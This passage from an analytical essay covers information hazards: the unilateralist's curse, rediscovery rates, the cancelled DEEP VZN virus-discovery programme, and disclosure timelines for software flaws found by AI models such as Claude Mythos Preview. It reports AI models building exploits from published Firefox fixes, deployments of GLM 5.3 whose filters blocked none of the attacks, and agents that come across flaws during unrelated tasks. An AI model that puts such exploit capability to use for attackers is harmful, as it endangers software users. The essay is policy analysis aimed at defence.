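Bostrom points out that people can exercise restraint without censorship by investing less in discovering certain things. He thinks the best response is often to carry on as if there were no hazard, because the information does more good than harm. Clumsy attempts at suppression can draw attention to a secret, and rules that restrict information have often served special interests. He leaves open whether societies should steer research away from dangerous areas or stay committed to free inquiry.

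### Ten actors who all mean well

A finding stays secret only if everyone who has it keeps quiet. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this can fail even when nobody is selfish. Suppose that publishing a certain finding would do more harm than good, and that ten research groups have made it. Each group judges the matter independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If p is each group's chance of error and N is the number of groups, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

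1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten groups each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 20 groups it is 64%, and with 100 it is over 99%. The most optimistic group decides for everybody, much as the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win the auction. When cheap search lets more groups make the same finding, each group has to be more careful just to keep the overall risk the same. To hold that risk at 5% with ten groups, each group would have to cut its own chance of error to about 0.5%.

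Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good hold back enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. They can do this by sharing their evidence, holding a vote or discounting their own optimism. In 1974, for example, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different sources until they had discussed the safety concerns together. The moratorium held until they met at a conference the following February.

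The 40% figure holds only if the groups make their errors independently. If they all rely on the same expert, they will mostly be right or wrong together, and the risk is closer to 5%. Giving every group a veto would create the opposite problem, because ten groups that each had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting would block a useful finding 40% of the time.

The paper also raises the historical objection that much progress came from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought this would do more harm than good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this history as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a bias toward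 acting alone did them good. In any case, the record is a weak guide to findings that could do enormous harm, because there have been few such findings and nobody can take back a publication.

### When others will find it anyway

Withholding a finding achieves little if someone else soon discovers it. If the annual rediscovery rate r stays constant, the chance that others still don't know of a finding after t years is (1 − r)^t. In the table, 6% and 20% are close to the lowest and highest rates researchers measured for software flaws before AI models were widely used. The 50% rate is an assumption about what could happen when many searchers use similar models.

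| Rediscovery rate per year | Still unknown after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 94% | 83% | 54% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |

If the chance that someone else finds the same hazard is 6% a year, a finder who tries to keep it secret for three years will usually succeed. At 50% a year, the attempt fails seven times out of eight, and the people who could have used those years to prepare won't have known they needed to. The chance may also jump when a better model comes out, so someone who withholds a finding today can't be sure how long it will stay secret.

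Defenders need to know about hazards. This is clearest in software, where maintainers can't fix a flaw they haven't heard of, but it is also true in biology. Lewis and colleagues describe scientists who believed they had found a toxin that no existing treatment could counter. They withheld its genetic sequence, even from many of the researchers who might have developed a treatment. When other laboratories eventually got samples, their results contradicted the original claim.

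The right choice also depends on who might misuse the finding. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the only likely attackers are a few highly skilled groups, people can share an easily found hazard widely because those groups probably know about it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing even an easy discovery may give most of them something they couldn't have found alone. Capable AI models complicate this advice. They let an unskilled person rediscover more, which weakens the case for secrecy, but they also let that person do more with what others publish, as Epoch AI's attacks built from Firefox fixes showed.

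Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing a hazard in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers. The team that found gaps in DNA-order screening did this by working with the screening software's providers to fix the gaps.

### A search opposed for what it might find

In October 2021, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced a five-year, $125 million programme called DEEP VZN to look for unknown animal viruses that might spread to people. According to Washington State University's *WSU to lead $125 million USAID project to detect emerging viruses* (2021), the programme would work with up to 12 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America to collect over 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife. Its leaders expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses and study the most dangerous more closely. Felix Lankester, the lead investigator, argued that outbreaks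 were likely to become more frequent as wild areas broke up, and that the world had to be ready.

If the programme had found 10,000 viruses, each would have cost about $12,500, compared with less than a dollar in the Serratus search of public archives. Most of the difference would have paid for collecting samples, training local staff and other work that Serratus didn't have to do.

Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opposed this kind of research before a congressional subcommittee that December. In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (Esvelt, 2021), he argued that scientists who showed that a particular virus could cause a pandemic would in effect be giving a weapon to the thousands of people with the skills to misuse the knowledge. He wanted to stop only the experiments that would make such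 a prediction credible, which he put at well under 1% of virology. Monitoring for outbreaks would continue and would receive the money those experiments had used.

He also thought the benefits were small. Moderna had designed its Covid-19 vaccine in less than two days, so knowing the virus in advance would have saved almost no design time. With so many viruses in nature, scientists were unlikely to identify the one that would cause the next pandemic.

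Esvelt expected people to object that somebody hostile would do the research anyway. He replied that terrorists and small rogue states generally lack the ability to do basic science on the scale required, and that leading scientists had spent well over $100 million without finding a truly credible threat. Powerful states could do the research but had little reason to, because a pandemic would also kill their own people. The United States and its allies were the main funders, so if they stopped, others probably wouldn't find such a threat for at least some years, and defenders could use that time.

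This argument depends on a low rediscovery rate, which depends on the search staying expensive. AI has made the computational part of this work cheaper since 2021, but confirming a prediction still takes laboratory experiments. If a $100 million search had found no credible threat, hostile groups would probably fail to find one too, but DEEP VZN might also have been less dangerous, and less useful, than either side supposed.

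The project's scientists acknowledged the risks but said in its defence that the aim was to help researchers in the partner countries do important disease surveillance as safely as possible (Donovan Smith, 2023, *Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns*). Tom Kawula, one of the project's leaders, said "we could have done a lot of good with this". Senator Jim Risch, a leading critic, said that the risks far outweighed the benefits and that USAID lacked the oversight to keep any viruses it found secure.

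In December 2021, two White House biosecurity officials privately advised USAID's head to shut the programme down, according to BMJ Group. USAID told Senate staff in July 2023 that it was ending the programme, and the public learned of the decision that September. The agency cited "the relative risks and impact of our programming". By then, the university and its partners had spent about $7.6 million, but field work had not begun, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*.

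Much of the criticism was about accidents, such as a researcher catching a virus in the field or a virus escaping from a laboratory. Better equipment and training can make accidents less likely, but they don't reduce the danger that someone will misuse a published result. USAID didn't say in its short statement which risk persuaded it, so the closure didn't show that Esvelt had won the argument.

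The benefits are also still disputed. *Virus Field Research* (2024), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that this kind of field work helps people respond to outbreaks and has some predictive value, but that its role in preventing them is hard to establish. That is partly because nobody can observe an outbreak that didn't happen. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research* reports that experts also disagree about the practical benefits of laboratory research on the most dangerous pathogens.

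### Deadlines, early access and pauses

Cancelling one search programme would not stop the search for software flaws, because too many other people are already looking. The debate about software flaws is therefore mostly about when to disclose them. Commonly, the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details after a fixed period, which gives the maintainers time to repair the flaw and a reason not to delay.

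For the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, Anthropic set the limit at 90 days plus another 45. In the meantime, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of some of the reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, so publishing it doesn't help attackers. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company already had the report when the hash was published.

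The 135 days start when Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, so the deadline doesn't limit how long a finding can wait for Anthropic to check it.

Anthropic also withheld the search tool itself. In April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to 11 partner organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software. Anthropic said it had no plans to release that model generally but hoped eventually to release similar ones with better safeguards. In October, it opened a wider programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. Ament and colleagues mention an OpenAI equivalent, Daybreak, that also gives defenders early access.

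In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow down so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. On November 30, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company is also delaying the training of its next model.

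Companies that restrict access decide which defenders get a head start. The first Glasswing partners were mostly large organizations that already had security staff, while many neglected programs have only a volunteer or two. Bostrom's warning about special interests also applies, because Anthropic sells access to the tools it restricts. This is a reason to want outsiders to check whether the restrictions work, though it doesn't make the restrictions wrong.

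### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM 5.3 in August. Both models have built exploits from published Firefox fixes, so limiting the release of Mythos Preview delayed wide access to this ability by less than five months. The delay may be longer for harder tasks, since GLM 5.3 failed against Chrome and Epoch AI's test didn't measure how well it finds new flaws.

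If Anthropic had reported a flaw on the day of the announcement, the 135-day limit would have run out on August 20. The head start was therefore just about long enough for one round of private reporting and repair. Mozilla used it to fix hundreds of Firefox flaws. But most of Anthropic's findings had not yet reached a maintainer when GLM 5.3 came out, so the head start had helped those programs very little.

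Suppose maintainers have 1,000 flaws to fix and can fix 100 a month. A four-month head start lets them fix 400. Doubling either the head start or the monthly repair rate would raise that to 800. Rivals limit how long a company can extend a head start, but governments and software companies can pay for more repair capacity. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) presents an article in which Melissa Hathaway calls for investment in repair capacity, especially automated repair, and for national and international coordination of patching.

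Anthropic's pause on releases has a similar limit. Suppose five companies have comparable models that are not yet safe to release, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that its model is safe. The chance that at least one releases its model is 67%. Competition for customers probably raises that chance. Misuse filters also protect the public only from models that have them. Ament and colleagues report that none of the companies that ran GLM 5.3 for them blocked the attacks.

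The training delay may give defenders even less time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project's response, Lifland (2026) reports that the project's forecasters estimate the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland argues that reducing the risks of very advanced AI enough would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, because the US lead over China is too short for one country to do it alone. Defenders could repair a lot of existing software in a few extra months, but not in two or three days.

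### Finds that nobody asked for

People can decide not to search for a hazard only if they choose what to look for. But an AI agent may come across one while doing another job, for instance by noticing a flaw in a program it is using. The incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 was of this kind.

Such finds could be common even if they are rare per task. Suppose a company's customers give its agents a million tasks a day, and an agent notes a suspected flaw during one in every 10,000. That makes 100 suspected flaws a day. If one in ten is real, the agents find 3,650 real flaws a year that nobody was looking for. If a person needs two hours to check each suspected flaw, checking alone takes 25 people working full time.

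It isn't clear who should do this work or who must report what it finds. The user who set the task is the first to receive the agent's output, but may not read all of it or recognize a flaw in it. The company that made the model has the expertise, but it would have to read its customers' private work and would build up a dangerous collection of unfixed flaws. The maintainers need the information most but have no way of knowing it exists. The European Union's reporting rule doesn't cover flaws found in other people's software.

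If nobody has a clear duty to report a flaw, each party can assume that another will. The duty should probably fall to whoever runs the agent, since they chose the task and control the results. AI companies could make reporting easier by having the agent list suspected flaws separately from its other output and by offering a private channel to maintainers. They could also have another model filter out false alarms, so that volunteer maintainers don't receive a hundred doubtful reports a day.

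This arrangement works less well in chemistry and biology, where there is usually no maintainer to tell. If an agent searching for medicines notes that a candidate is probably a potent poison, publishing the note could help an attacker. Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to consider such hazards before starting work. A laboratory that uses agents could decide in advance who may see unexpected results and which ones to delete.

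Search results can be dangerous even if nobody has read them. Companies may keep records of what their agents did, and those records can describe flaws that no employee knows about. A thief who copied the records could have a model pick out the useful parts, as researchers did with Enron's emails.
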